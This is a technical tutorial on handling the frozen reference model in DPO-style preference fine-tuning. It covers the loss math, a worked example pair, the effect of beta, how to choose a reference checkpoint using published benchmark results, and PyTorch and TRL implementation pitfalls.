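# Handling the reference model in DPO-style training code

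## What the reference model contributes to the loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, holds a prompt and two completions, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate reward model on the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high-reward answers. DPO needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Open model projects still rely on it. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the models with a DPO stage, though he judges that the method leads to a solid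 model rather than the best one.

A DPO run normally starts from an SFT model, which is a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The training code loads this checkpoint as the policy, the model whose weights it updates. DPO also needs a frozen reference model, which in the standard setup is another copy of the same SFT checkpoint. The loss subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities from the policy's. The reference model receives no gradient, generates no text during training, and is not deployed afterwards.

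### Where the reference comes from

The reference model is a leftover from RLHF. The objective there is to find a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ without moving far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a completion sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's, averaged over the policy's completions. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and that without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

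This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each completion by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalises. Rearranging this formula gives a reward for any policy, equal to beta times the gap between the policy's log-probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both completions in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels when the loss compares them. The remaining part, beta times the log-probability gap, is the implicit reward. DPO trains on it directly, so standard DPO code never computes a KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model.

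### The loss and its gradient

A completion's log-probability is the sum over its tokens of the log-probability that a model gives each one, given the prompt. The policy margin is the policy's log-probability for the chosen completion minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and the reference margin is the same difference under the reference model. With $m_\theta$ for the policy margin and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference margin, the DPO loss on one pair is

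$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Behind this form stands the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which assumes that the chance of a rater choosing one completion over another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. The loss is therefore the negative log-probability of the choice that the rater actually made.

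The gradient shows more plainly what the reference model does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\;\sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\;\nabla_\theta\, m_\theta$$

The reference margin is constant with respect to the policy's weights, so it drops out of the differentiated term on the right. It remains only in the logistic factor, the gradient weight, which lies between 0 and 1. With any reference model, a pair pushes the policy towards the chosen completion and away from the rejected one. The reference model affects how strongly that pair pushes compared with the others in the batch. The weight is near 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected completion, and it falls towards 0 as the policy margin rises above the reference margin.

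Rafailov and colleagues argue that this weighting matters because an unweighted baseline, which raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one, degenerated on summarisation, in one case repeating the word "when" over and over. This is good evidence for using a weight that fades, but it doesn't show whether that weight needs the reference margin, since a weight computed from the policy margin alone would also fade.

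(Anyone checking an implementation against the paper should use the gradient in its Section 4. Appendix A.4 prints the argument of the logistic function with the sign reversed.)

### A worked pair

Take one pair, with beta at 0.1, some way into training:

| | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen completion | −120 | −118 | +0.2 |
| Rejected completion | −100 | −106 | −0.6 |
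| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | −20 | −12 | 0.8 |

In code the calculation takes a few lines:

```
policy_margin = policy_chosen - policy_rejected      # -118 + 106 = -12
ref_margin    = ref_chosen - ref_rejected            # -120 + 100 = -20
z             = beta * (policy_margin - ref_margin)  # 0.1 * 8 = 0.8
loss          = -log_sigmoid(z)                      # 0.371
weight        = sigmoid(-z)                          # 0.31, implied by the gradient
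```

At the start of the run, the policy and the reference model are the same network. Both margins are −20, so their difference is 0, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \ln 2 = 0.693$, and the gradient weight is 0.5. Every pair starts with this loss and gradient weight, whatever its reference margin and whatever the beta, so the first logged loss is a convenient check on the setup. Since then, the loss on this pair has nearly halved, and its gradient weight has fallen to about three fifths of its initial value.

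The implicit reward is +0.2 for the chosen completion and −0.6 for the rejected one, so it ranks the pair correctly. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, would count this pair as a success in its logged metric `rewards/accuracies`, which, according to the *DPO Trainer* documentation, is the share of pairs on which the chosen completion has the higher implicit reward. But the policy still gives the rejected completion the higher probability, by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. Training has reduced that factor from $e^{20}$, but users sample from the policy, not from the ratio between the policy and the reference.

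*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) derives how far the loss must fall before the policy ranks a pair correctly. If the reference model gives the rejected completion a log-probability that is higher than the chosen one's by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $c = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that threshold is 0.127, well below the current 0.371, and the gradient weight has shrunk to 0.12 by the time the policy reaches it.

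In practice the ranking seldom flips. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At the point of lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs had changed order. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only on that dataset. They also decline to treat ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality, and length is one reason for caution. A completion's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer completions tend to score lower. If the chosen completion in the example has 150 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their log-probabilities under the reference model average −0.8 and −1.0 per token. The pair is pessimistic even though the chosen text is more probable per token.

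### Two numbers per pair

In standard DPO, a frozen reference model with billions of weights contributes two numbers per pair to the loss. In the example they are −120 and −100. The loss and the gradient use only their difference, but training code can use the separate values to log an implicit reward for each completion. Because the reference model stays frozen, the numbers are the same in every epoch and can be stored in a file. *Reference logprobs cache (DPO)*, published by camilablank, stores two 32-bit values for each of the 259,922 pairs in one training set, or about 2 megabytes.

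The reference model's two log-probabilities act as a fixed offset. DPO measures the policy margin of the example pair from −20 instead of from 0, so a policy margin of −12 counts as +8. If the offset were zero and nothing else changed, the same policy on the same pair would have a scaled margin of −1.2, a loss of 1.46 and a gradient weight of 0.77. The pair's gradient weight, which was shrinking, would then be among the largest in the batch.

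The reference model affects the loss only through its log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. Choosing a different checkpoint changes these values, as does updating the reference model during a run. A correct implementation gets the same values whether it keeps the reference model in memory or runs it once before training. If a bug corrupts them, training continues with the wrong values and raises no error, because the loss can be computed from any two finite numbers.

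The offset applies only to the margin and leaves the level of each log-probability free. If training lowered both of the policy's values in the example by a further 50, to −168 and −156, the margin would still be −12 and the loss would still be 0.371. Log-probabilities do fall during training. Lambert shows a DPO run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin between the implicit rewards widens while the log-probability of the chosen completions can still drift down. Hugging Face's documentation likewise describes DPO as working, in practice, mostly by suppressing rejected completions. When both completions lose probability, the loss for that pair does not determine which other completions gain it.

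### What beta does

Beta multiplies the difference between the two margins, and in DPO a higher value holds the policy closer to the reference. Hugging Face describes beta as controlling "the strength of the preference signal", which can sound like the opposite to a newcomer. A comment in the README of *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, another training library, explains that lower values mean caring less about the reference model. The two descriptions are consistent because of how beta affects the gradient weight. With a large beta, a small gain over the reference margin already produces a large scaled margin, so the loss saturates and the pair's gradient becomes small before the policy has moved far from the reference.

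Chen and colleagues also give the policy margin that perfect training would reach. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen completion, and the data record that share faithfully, the optimum is

$$m^{*} = m_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This puts a price on a bad reference margin. For the example pair, with its reference margin of −20, the optimum ranks the chosen completion higher only if $\alpha$ exceeds $\sigma(20\beta)$:

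| Beta | Scaled margin | Loss | Gradient weight | Share of raters needed for a correct ranking at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.654 | 0.48 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 99.995% |

At a beta of 0.5, the policy would in effect inherit the reference model's ranking of this pair, even if it were trained on flawless data. People often leave beta at its default, although changing it can make a large difference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 unless they noted otherwise, and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. Torchtune, a fine-tuning library for PyTorch, also defaults to 0.1, according to PyTorch's *DPOLoss* page.

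Most preference datasets, however, record only a single label per pair, from one rater or from a majority. Taken at face value, that label means $\alpha = 1$, and the formula gives an infinite optimal margin. Beta then controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but it doesn't set a stopping point for the pair. The final policy also depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs, so a beta from one run can't safely be reused in another with a different schedule.

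### Which losses need a reference

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a response to that missing stopping point. It keeps the difference between the policy margin and the reference margin but replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance to a finite target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

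The IPO paper writes $\tau$ where this formula has $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target is 5. The example pair is at 8, so IPO would pull the policy margin down by 3, while DPO would still push it up with a weight of 0.31. Both losses use the same two reference numbers.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is designed for single completions labeled good or bad. Its loss compares each completion's log-ratio between the policy and the reference model with an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models. To get that estimate, the code pairs each prompt with a completion from another prompt in the batch and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, so it also needs reference log-probabilities for them.

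Other losses drop the reference model. Lambert describes two, Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). Chen and colleagues describe a third, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which uses only the policy margin.

| Loss | Needs a reference model? | Reference values per training example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Two: chosen and rejected completion |
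| IPO | Yes | The same two |
| KTO | Yes | One for the labelled completion, one for the mismatched completion |
| ORPO | No | None |
| SimPO | No | None |
| CPO | No | None |

### The main code bases

Five code bases come up repeatedly in what follows.

- **The original DPO repository.** The README of *direct preference optimization* describes a reference implementation with two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then preference learning on the resulting model.
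- **HALOs.** This library first appeared with the KTO paper, covers DPO, KTO, ORPO and an offline form of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and trades some features for code that is small enough to modify.
- **TRL.** Hugging Face's library has separate trainers for DPO and KTO, and the latter, according to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation, requires more than one example per device under its default loss because of the mismatched pairs.
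- **open-instruct.** This is the post-training code of Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, and Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* page links the SFT and DPO checkpoints of its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models.
- **torchtune.** It offers DPO recipes for full fine-tuning and for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and it adapted its DPO loss from TRL's.

You can't reliably tell from an option's name in these libraries whether it needs a reference model. Open-instruct's default loss is `dpo_norm`, for which Ai2 refers readers to the SimPO paper. It shares only SimPO's division by completion length. Unlike SimPO, it still subtracts reference log-probabilities, averaged per token.

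## Choosing the checkpoint that serves as reference

Any language model that can score the two completions of a pair can serve as the reference. Most runs use the checkpoint that training starts from, but the loss doesn't require this, and a different checkpoint changes the reference margin on every pair. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the reference-free loss of that name, rewrites the DPO loss with beta times the reference margin as a separate target margin for each pair, so choosing a checkpoint sets those targets.

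The rows below use the same example pair, with a policy that starts from the SFT model, so its margin starts at −20. The first row is the usual setup, and the other two use made-up references.

| Reference model | Reference margin | Initial loss at beta 0.1 | Initial gradient weight at beta 0.1 | Initial gradient weight at beta 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | −20 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
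| A model that favours the chosen completion | +5 | 2.58 | 0.92 | almost 1 |
| A model that favours the rejected completion even more | −40 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.000000002 |

Once the reference differs from the starting policy, the first logged loss is no longer 0.693, so you can't use that value to check the setup. Beta also affects how pairs are weighted from the first step. With beta at 1.0, pairs whose policy margin is well below the reference margin get nearly full gradient weight, and pairs whose policy margin is well above it get almost none.

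### The SFT model that training starts from

The default of using the SFT model as reference comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who expected the reference model to generate both completions, which people would then label. They use the SFT model because, they say, SFT models produced the preference datasets.

That premise often fails today. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind most of the experiments below, contains completions from several language models, scored by GPT-4. A team can restore the premise by sampling its own pairs. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for two instruct models by drawing six completions per prompt and using a reward model to pick the best and the worst. On average, the two completions differed in length by 22% to 30% of the longer one, compared with 47% in UltraFeedback. Length should therefore distort the summed reference margins less.

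Under this default, all pairs start with equal gradient weights. Pan and colleagues consider this a drawback because other work on reweighting suggests that unequal weights can help. They also warn that the reference may limit the policy's performance later in the run.

Recent open recipes keep the default anyway. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, calls its reference the initial reference policy. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* places DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning in that pipeline, so the initial policy is presumably the SFT checkpoint. *Limite 1B* (2026) starts policy and reference from the same "distilled soup" (a soup is an average of several models' weights). *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B and computes the reference log-probabilities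 from it before the first update.

All three set beta to 5, compared with the usual 0.1. This value is meant for length-normalised DPO, the loss that open-instruct calls `dpo_norm`. In the example, where the chosen completion has 150 tokens and the rejected one 100, the log-ratios of +2 and −6 become +0.013 and −0.06 per token. Multiplying their difference by a beta of 5 gives a scaled margin of 0.37, less than half of the 0.8 that the summed loss gives at beta 0.1. Using a beta of 5 with a loss that sums over tokens will keep the policy almost unchanged.

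Ai2 had chosen this loss a year earlier. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only length-normalised DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall. *SimPO* found weaker support for length normalisation, which clearly helped DPO in only one setting, where the data had a strong length bias.

The reference for SmolLM3 is less certain. Hugging Face's model card, *SmolLM3 3B*, lists supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by Anchored Preference Optimization, a DPO variant. The SFT checkpoint was therefore probably the reference, but the order of the stages doesn't confirm it. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) ran length-normalised DPO on SmolLM3's SFT checkpoint and seven others, with a beta of 0.5 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 5 for the rest. These settings don't document Hugging Face's own run.

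You also get the default if you don't specify a reference model. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) traced its own DPO runs through the fine-tuning toolkit LLaMA-Factory and TRL. No reference model was specified in its configurations, so the code made a frozen copy of the policy it had just loaded and used that as the reference.

### When no SFT model exists

When a project has a pretrained base model and a preference dataset but no supervised fine-tuned model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the base model on the chosen completions and using the result as the reference. This is meant to reduce distribution shift. The completions came from another model that is unavailable, and fine-tuning on the chosen ones brings the reference closer to that model's output.

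Fine-tuning directly raises the log-probabilities of the chosen completions. It usually raises those of the rejected ones too, because both answer the same prompt in a similar style, so the margin changes by less than the chosen log-probability does. Suppose the base model gives the chosen completion −150 and the rejected one −115. If fine-tuning brings them to −120 and −100, the reference margin goes from −35 to −20, and the pair is still pessimistic, though less so.

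A model fine-tuned for long enough on the chosen completions nearly memorises them. Their log-probabilities then have little room left to rise, so DPO can widen the margin only by lowering the log-probabilities of the rejected completions. A general instruction dataset, if one is available, is the better choice because it avoids this problem.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* includes runs that deliberately skip this step and apply DPO directly to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with the same base model as reference. The code runs this way, but the reference margins then come from a model that has had no training on answering instructions. The same thing can happen by accident in adapter setups.

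### Instruct models and stronger models

The simplest way to use somebody else's instruct model is to train it, which makes it both the starting policy and the reference, as in the default setup. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2 for plain DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. In this benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers with GPT-4's own. The scores here are length-controlled win rates in percent, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. DPO reached 22.6 when it started from an SFT model built on the base Mistral 7B, though with different preference data.

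The less common option is to train your own SFT model and use the instruct model only for log-probabilities. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) is the main controlled study of this. It is two years old, and the models it covers all have 7 billion parameters, apart from one check at 1.5 billion.

Liu and colleagues started from two SFT models. One is the Zephyr project's Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the UltraChat dialogues. The other is Tülu 2 7B, which builds on Llama 2. They trained both for three epochs on the 64,000 pairs of UltraFeedback. In each pair, the chosen completion is the one GPT-4 scored highest of four, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and scored it on AlpacaEval 2.

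They first swept beta with each SFT model as its own reference. Then they tried two stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.55 and 34.40 on their own. A dash marks a combination they did not run.

| Beta | Mistral policy, own SFT reference | Mistral policy, Mistral-Instruct reference | Mistral policy, Llama 3 70B reference | Tülu policy, own SFT reference | Tülu policy, Mistral-Instruct reference | Tülu policy, Llama 3 70B reference |
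|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | – | – | 8.50 | – | – |
| 10 | – | 18.74 | 13.29 | – | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1.0 | – | **20.25** | 9.59 | – | **7.85** | **11.17** |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 9.38 | degenerate | 10.31 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | – | – | 9.96 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | – | – | **10.46** | – | – |
| 0.01 | **16.25** | 17.18 | **15.37** | 7.86 | degenerate | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate | degenerate | 3.29 |

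With the SFT model as reference, the common β of 0.1 was too high for both policies, but performance dropped sharply just below the best value. The Mistral policy lost almost four points when β fell from 0.01 to 0.005. The Tülu policy peaked at 0.02, was worse at 0.01 than the SFT model it started from, and produced degenerate text at 0.005. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also did best at 0.02.

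Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in the log-probabilities. The share of validation pairs that the Mistral policy itself ranks correctly rose from 50% at a beta of 0.1 to 61% at 0.01 and 70% at 0.005, so a lower beta does free the policy from the reference's rankings. It also let the probabilities of a few tokens run to extremes. The end-of-sequence token lost the most, which made the answers longer. (They also tried losses without a reference model, and DPO with a tuned beta came out ahead.)

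The stronger references gave mixed results. Compared with the SFT reference, Mistral-Instruct raised the Mistral policy's best score by 4.0 points, while Llama 3 70B, by far the strongest model in the study, lowered it by 0.9. For the Tülu policy, Llama 3 70B raised the best score by 0.7 points, but Mistral-Instruct left the policy below its own SFT score at every beta.

Liu and colleagues propose that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, meaning similar in architecture or pretraining data. They describe the two Mistral models as descendants of one base model, and Tülu 2 and Llama 3 both belong to the Llama line. The results fit this pattern, but there are only four pairings, and two of the differences are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 804 prompts in this study. If each comparison counts as a plain win or loss, a score near 16 has a standard error of about 1.3 points,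 and one near 10 has a standard error of about 1.1. The gain of 0.7 and the loss of 0.9, both with Llama 3 as the reference, are smaller than these standard errors. Each is also a difference between best-of-several results, and the Mistral policy's scores with Llama 3 rise and fall with beta in a way that looks like noise.

The two results with Mistral-Instruct are more solid. The same reference model helped one policy by 4.0 points and hurt the other by 2.6, so the reference's strength alone can't explain the results. This is decent evidence that compatibility between policy and reference matters, but it doesn't show what makes them compatible. In the successful pairing, the two models share a size, architecture, tokenizer and developer, and the study can't separate the effects of these factors. Liu and colleagues say the field lacks a tool for measuring compatibility. They consider the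 KL divergence between the two models, but estimates of it are very noisy.

A more basic objection to the best result in the table is that the Mistral policy reached 20.25 with the help of a reference that scores 20.55 without further training. A team that can run Mistral-Instruct as a reference could deploy it as it is, or train it and probably do much better, judging by the 35.1 that Yuan and colleagues report. Using a stronger model as the reference makes sense mainly when its size, its licence, or a project's need to know all of its training data rules it out as a starting point.

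### How a reference with another tokenizer can work

DPO can use a reference model whose tokeniser differs from the policy's, because it uses only the log-probability of the whole completion. Tülu 2 and Llama 3, for example, split text into tokens differently, but each can tokenise the same completion in its own way and sum the log-probabilities of its own tokens. If one model splits the text into 150 tokens and the other into 120, both sums still estimate how probable that text is.

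When the reference model's tokeniser differs from the policy's, code that sends one tokenised batch through both models would feed the reference token IDs that stand for different words, and the loss would still be finite. The reference needs its own pass over the raw text, with its own tokeniser and chat template, which is easiest to do before training.

Length normalisation needs more care when the two models tokenise text differently. *Limite 1B* averages per-token log-ratios in its loss, and these don't exist if the tokens don't line up. *Olmo 3* divides the log-ratio of the whole completion by a single length, which still works. Averaging each model's log-probability over its own tokens introduces an error. If both models give a completion a log-probability of −120, but over 150 and 120 tokens, the averages are −0.8 and −1.0. The loss then includes a difference of 0.2 per token even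 though the models agree, and a beta of 5 turns this into an implicit reward of 1.0. Only part of this error cancels between the chosen and the rejected completion.

### A model already trained on the same preferences

An extra training run can always produce a compatible and somewhat stronger reference. *Pre-DPO* trains the SFT model on the preference data with DPO or SimPO, freezes the result as the reference, then returns to the original SFT checkpoint and trains it with DPO on the same data. This restart distinguishes the method from schemes that change the reference while the policy continues training.

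Suppose the first run ended with the policy margin of the example pair at −12. The second run uses that as its reference margin, and its policy starts over at −20. With beta at 0.1, the pair now begins with a gradient weight of 0.69 instead of 0.5. When the policy gets back to −12, the weight is still 0.5, whereas in the first run it had fallen to 0.31 at that margin. A pair that the first run failed to move starts at 0.5, and a pair that it moved the wrong way starts below that. The second run therefore gives more weight to the pairs that the first run learned. This is useful if the remaining pairs have wrong labels, but less so if they are just hard.

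Pan and colleagues tested the recipe on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The scores are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | Second run with the DPO-trained reference | SimPO | Second run with the SimPO-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, own SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, own SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
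| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The second run scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it scored higher in seven of eight. The extra compute alone doesn't explain this. Two epochs of ordinary DPO used the same amount of compute and reached 11.0 and 35.2 on the two Llama models, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 for the recipe.

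Another experiment in the same paper shows how noisy these scores are. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback at random into halves A and B and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. Ordinary DPO scored 11.6 after training on A and 13.9 after training on B, a difference of 2.3 points, which is about as much as the average benefit of the method. The trained reference added 2.3 points on half A but only 0.2 on half B. They conclude that a reference works best on pairs it has already seen, and such a reference did score higher on both halves, by 1.0 and 0.3 points. With this much noise, the agreement across eight comparisons is much better evidence than any single gain.

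Liu and colleagues had tried nearly the same thing a year earlier. They used their best DPO-trained Mistral checkpoint, which scored 16.24 in that comparison, as the reference for a new run from the SFT model. This scored 16.75 at a beta of 1.0 and between 14.80 and 15.20 at the four other values they tried. The half-point gain at the best beta does not justify two training runs.

Yuan and colleagues report the largest effect, but with a modified loss. Their method, HyPO, sets the reference margin to zero wherever it is negative, so the example pair would have a reference margin of 0 instead of −20. They combine this with a reference of the same architecture that has already gone through SimPO. Without that reference, the score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7 to 29.3 for the Llama 3 8B model that started from its own SFT, and from 49.5 to 45.3 for the instruct model. The instruct model's raw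 win rate, without the length correction, hardly changed (46.2 and 45.9). It is unclear how much of this would carry over to plain DPO, since HyPO zeroes out the reference margins that cause the most trouble.

In the same paper, Yuan and colleagues measured how far a better reference improves the margins by scoring UltraFeedback's training pairs with the base Llama 3 8B, its SFT version and the SimPO-trained version. The margins rose with each stage of training, but about 45% of pairs were still pessimistic under the SimPO-trained model. The margins are computed from summed log-probabilities, so response length accounts for some of those pessimistic pairs.

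A stronger reference thus makes fewer pairs pessimistic, but the higher beta that tends to suit it holds the policy more firmly to the wrong order on the pessimistic pairs that remain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that RLHF's optimal policy can get such pairs wrong for the same reason, and argue that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when that happens.

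All the experiments that isolate the choice of reference use models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* and *Tulu 3* ran DPO at 32 and 70 billion parameters, respectively, and a second run at that scale takes substantial compute. The 70-billion-parameter DPO run of *Tulu 3* took 19 hours on 64 H100 GPUs, or about 1,200 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter run.

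### Which reference to use

For most runs, the evidence supports a short rule:

- If you have an SFT or instruct checkpoint to train, use that same checkpoint as the reference.
- If you have only a base model, fine-tune it first, on the chosen completions if there is nothing better, and use the result as both policy and reference.
- If a stronger model is available, try to start from it. Use it as a mere reference only when you can't, and then prefer a model of the same family and size.
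- If a second run is affordable and your evaluation can detect a gain of two points, try a reference trained on the same preferences.

Whichever reference you change to, tune beta again. The best value went up in nearly every case where a new reference helped:

| Policy | New reference | Best beta with own SFT or instruct model as reference | Best beta with new reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
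| Mistral 7B SFT | its own DPO-trained version | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Tülu 2 7B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B SFT | its own DPO- or SimPO-trained version | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | its own DPO- or SimPO-trained version | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B SFT | its own DPO- or SimPO-trained version | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | its own DPO- or SimPO-trained version | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.1 |

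One would expect this from the RLHF objective, since a policy gains more from staying close to a good model than to a mediocre one. Keeping the old beta can cancel the benefit. At a beta of 0.01, the Mistral policy with its DPO-trained reference scored 15.07, more than a point below ordinary DPO at the same beta. A sweep over 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 covers most of the range in the table for losses that sum over tokens.

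A fair comparison requires tuning beta for the old reference as well as the new one. The Mistral policy scores 6.2 points higher with Mistral-Instruct as the reference than with the SFT reference at the default beta of 0.1, but tuning beta for the SFT reference gains 2.2 of those points.

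## Running the reference model alongside training

The most direct way to use a reference checkpoint is as a live reference, a second model that stays loaded during training and scores every batch. In full-weight training, where the optimizer updates every weight of the policy, the code then holds two complete networks. (Training only an adapter can avoid the second copy, and storing the reference's log-probabilities beforehand removes it from the training run.)

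### A training step with two models

In simplified PyTorch, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
policy    = load(sft_path)
reference = load(sft_path)              # or a copy of the policy
reference.requires_grad_(False)         # freeze
disable_dropout(policy)
disable_dropout(reference)

def completion_logps(model, ids, mask): # mask: 1 on completion tokens, else 0
    logits = model(ids).logits[:, :-1].float()
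    logps  = logits.log_softmax(-1).gather(2, ids[:, 1:, None]).squeeze(2)
    return (logps * mask[:, 1:]).sum(1)

for ids, mask in loader:                # chosen and rejected completions together
    with torch.no_grad():
        ref_logps = completion_logps(reference, ids, mask)
    policy_logps = completion_logps(policy, ids, mask)
    loss = dpo_loss(policy_logps, ref_logps, beta)
    loss.backward()
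    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

A language model's output at one position gives the probabilities of the next token, so the function drops the last output and the first token to align them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* (2025), part of the training library NeMo RL, handles the same shift by rotating the reference log-probabilities one place to the left. It also doubles the batch size it passes to the model, because each pair contributes two sequences and both must be in the same micro-batch.

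Both models need the same mask, which removes the prompt and the padding from the sum. If the reference's sum included the end-of-sequence token and the policy's didn't, the mismatch would add an offset to the loss that doesn't come from any difference between the models. Truncation has to match too. TRL cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by default, and the comparison is still fair as long as both models receive the shortened text.

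The sums should be in float32. The 16-bit format bf16, which most large models use for their weights, has only eight significant bits, so neighbouring values near −120 are 0.5 apart, which is too coarse for a loss that depends on differences of a few units.

With `no_grad`, PyTorch doesn't keep the reference model's intermediate activations, because no backward pass will run through that model. Running the reference model first also lets the code free its large output tensor before the policy's activations take up memory.

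Dropout randomly zeroes activations during training. If it stays on, the same network gives a different log-probability each time it scores the same text, so the policy and reference log-probabilities differ before training has changed anything. If this adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the difference between the two margins, then at beta 0.1 the scaled margin has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average initial loss rises from 0.693 to about 0.72. Worse, the gradient weights vary at random from pair to pair. Hugging Face therefore disables dropout in both models by default (`disable_dropout=True`). This changes little for Llama models, whose configuration already sets dropout to zero, but GPT-2 has it on.

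### What TRL uses when you name no reference

With `ref_model=None`, TRL's reference model is the model you pass in, in its state before DPO training starts. Hugging Face documents this behavior but not whether the trainer copies the weights in memory or reloads them from the same path. EasyDeL, another training library, copies them in memory.

The two methods give the same reference unless your script changed the weights after loading them, for instance by merging an adapter or averaging several checkpoints. If you save the changed model to disk and load it from there before building the trainer, the reference will be the same whichever method the library uses.

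More trouble comes from the words "the model you pass in", because that model isn't always the SFT model. Take a run that starts from `sft-model` and stops halfway, with the policy margin of the example pair at −12. There are two ways to continue it:

```
# Correct: the SFT model remains the reference
trainer = DPOTrainer(model="sft-model", args=args, train_dataset=data)
trainer.train(resume_from_checkpoint="run/checkpoint-1000")

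# Wrong: the half-trained checkpoint becomes the reference
trainer = DPOTrainer(model="run/checkpoint-1000", args=args, train_dataset=data)
trainer.train()
```

In the correct version, the constructor sets up the reference from the SFT model, and `train()` then restores the policy, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule from the checkpoint. In the wrong version, the constructor sets up the reference from the checkpoint instead. The run continues without an error, and the loss may well go down.

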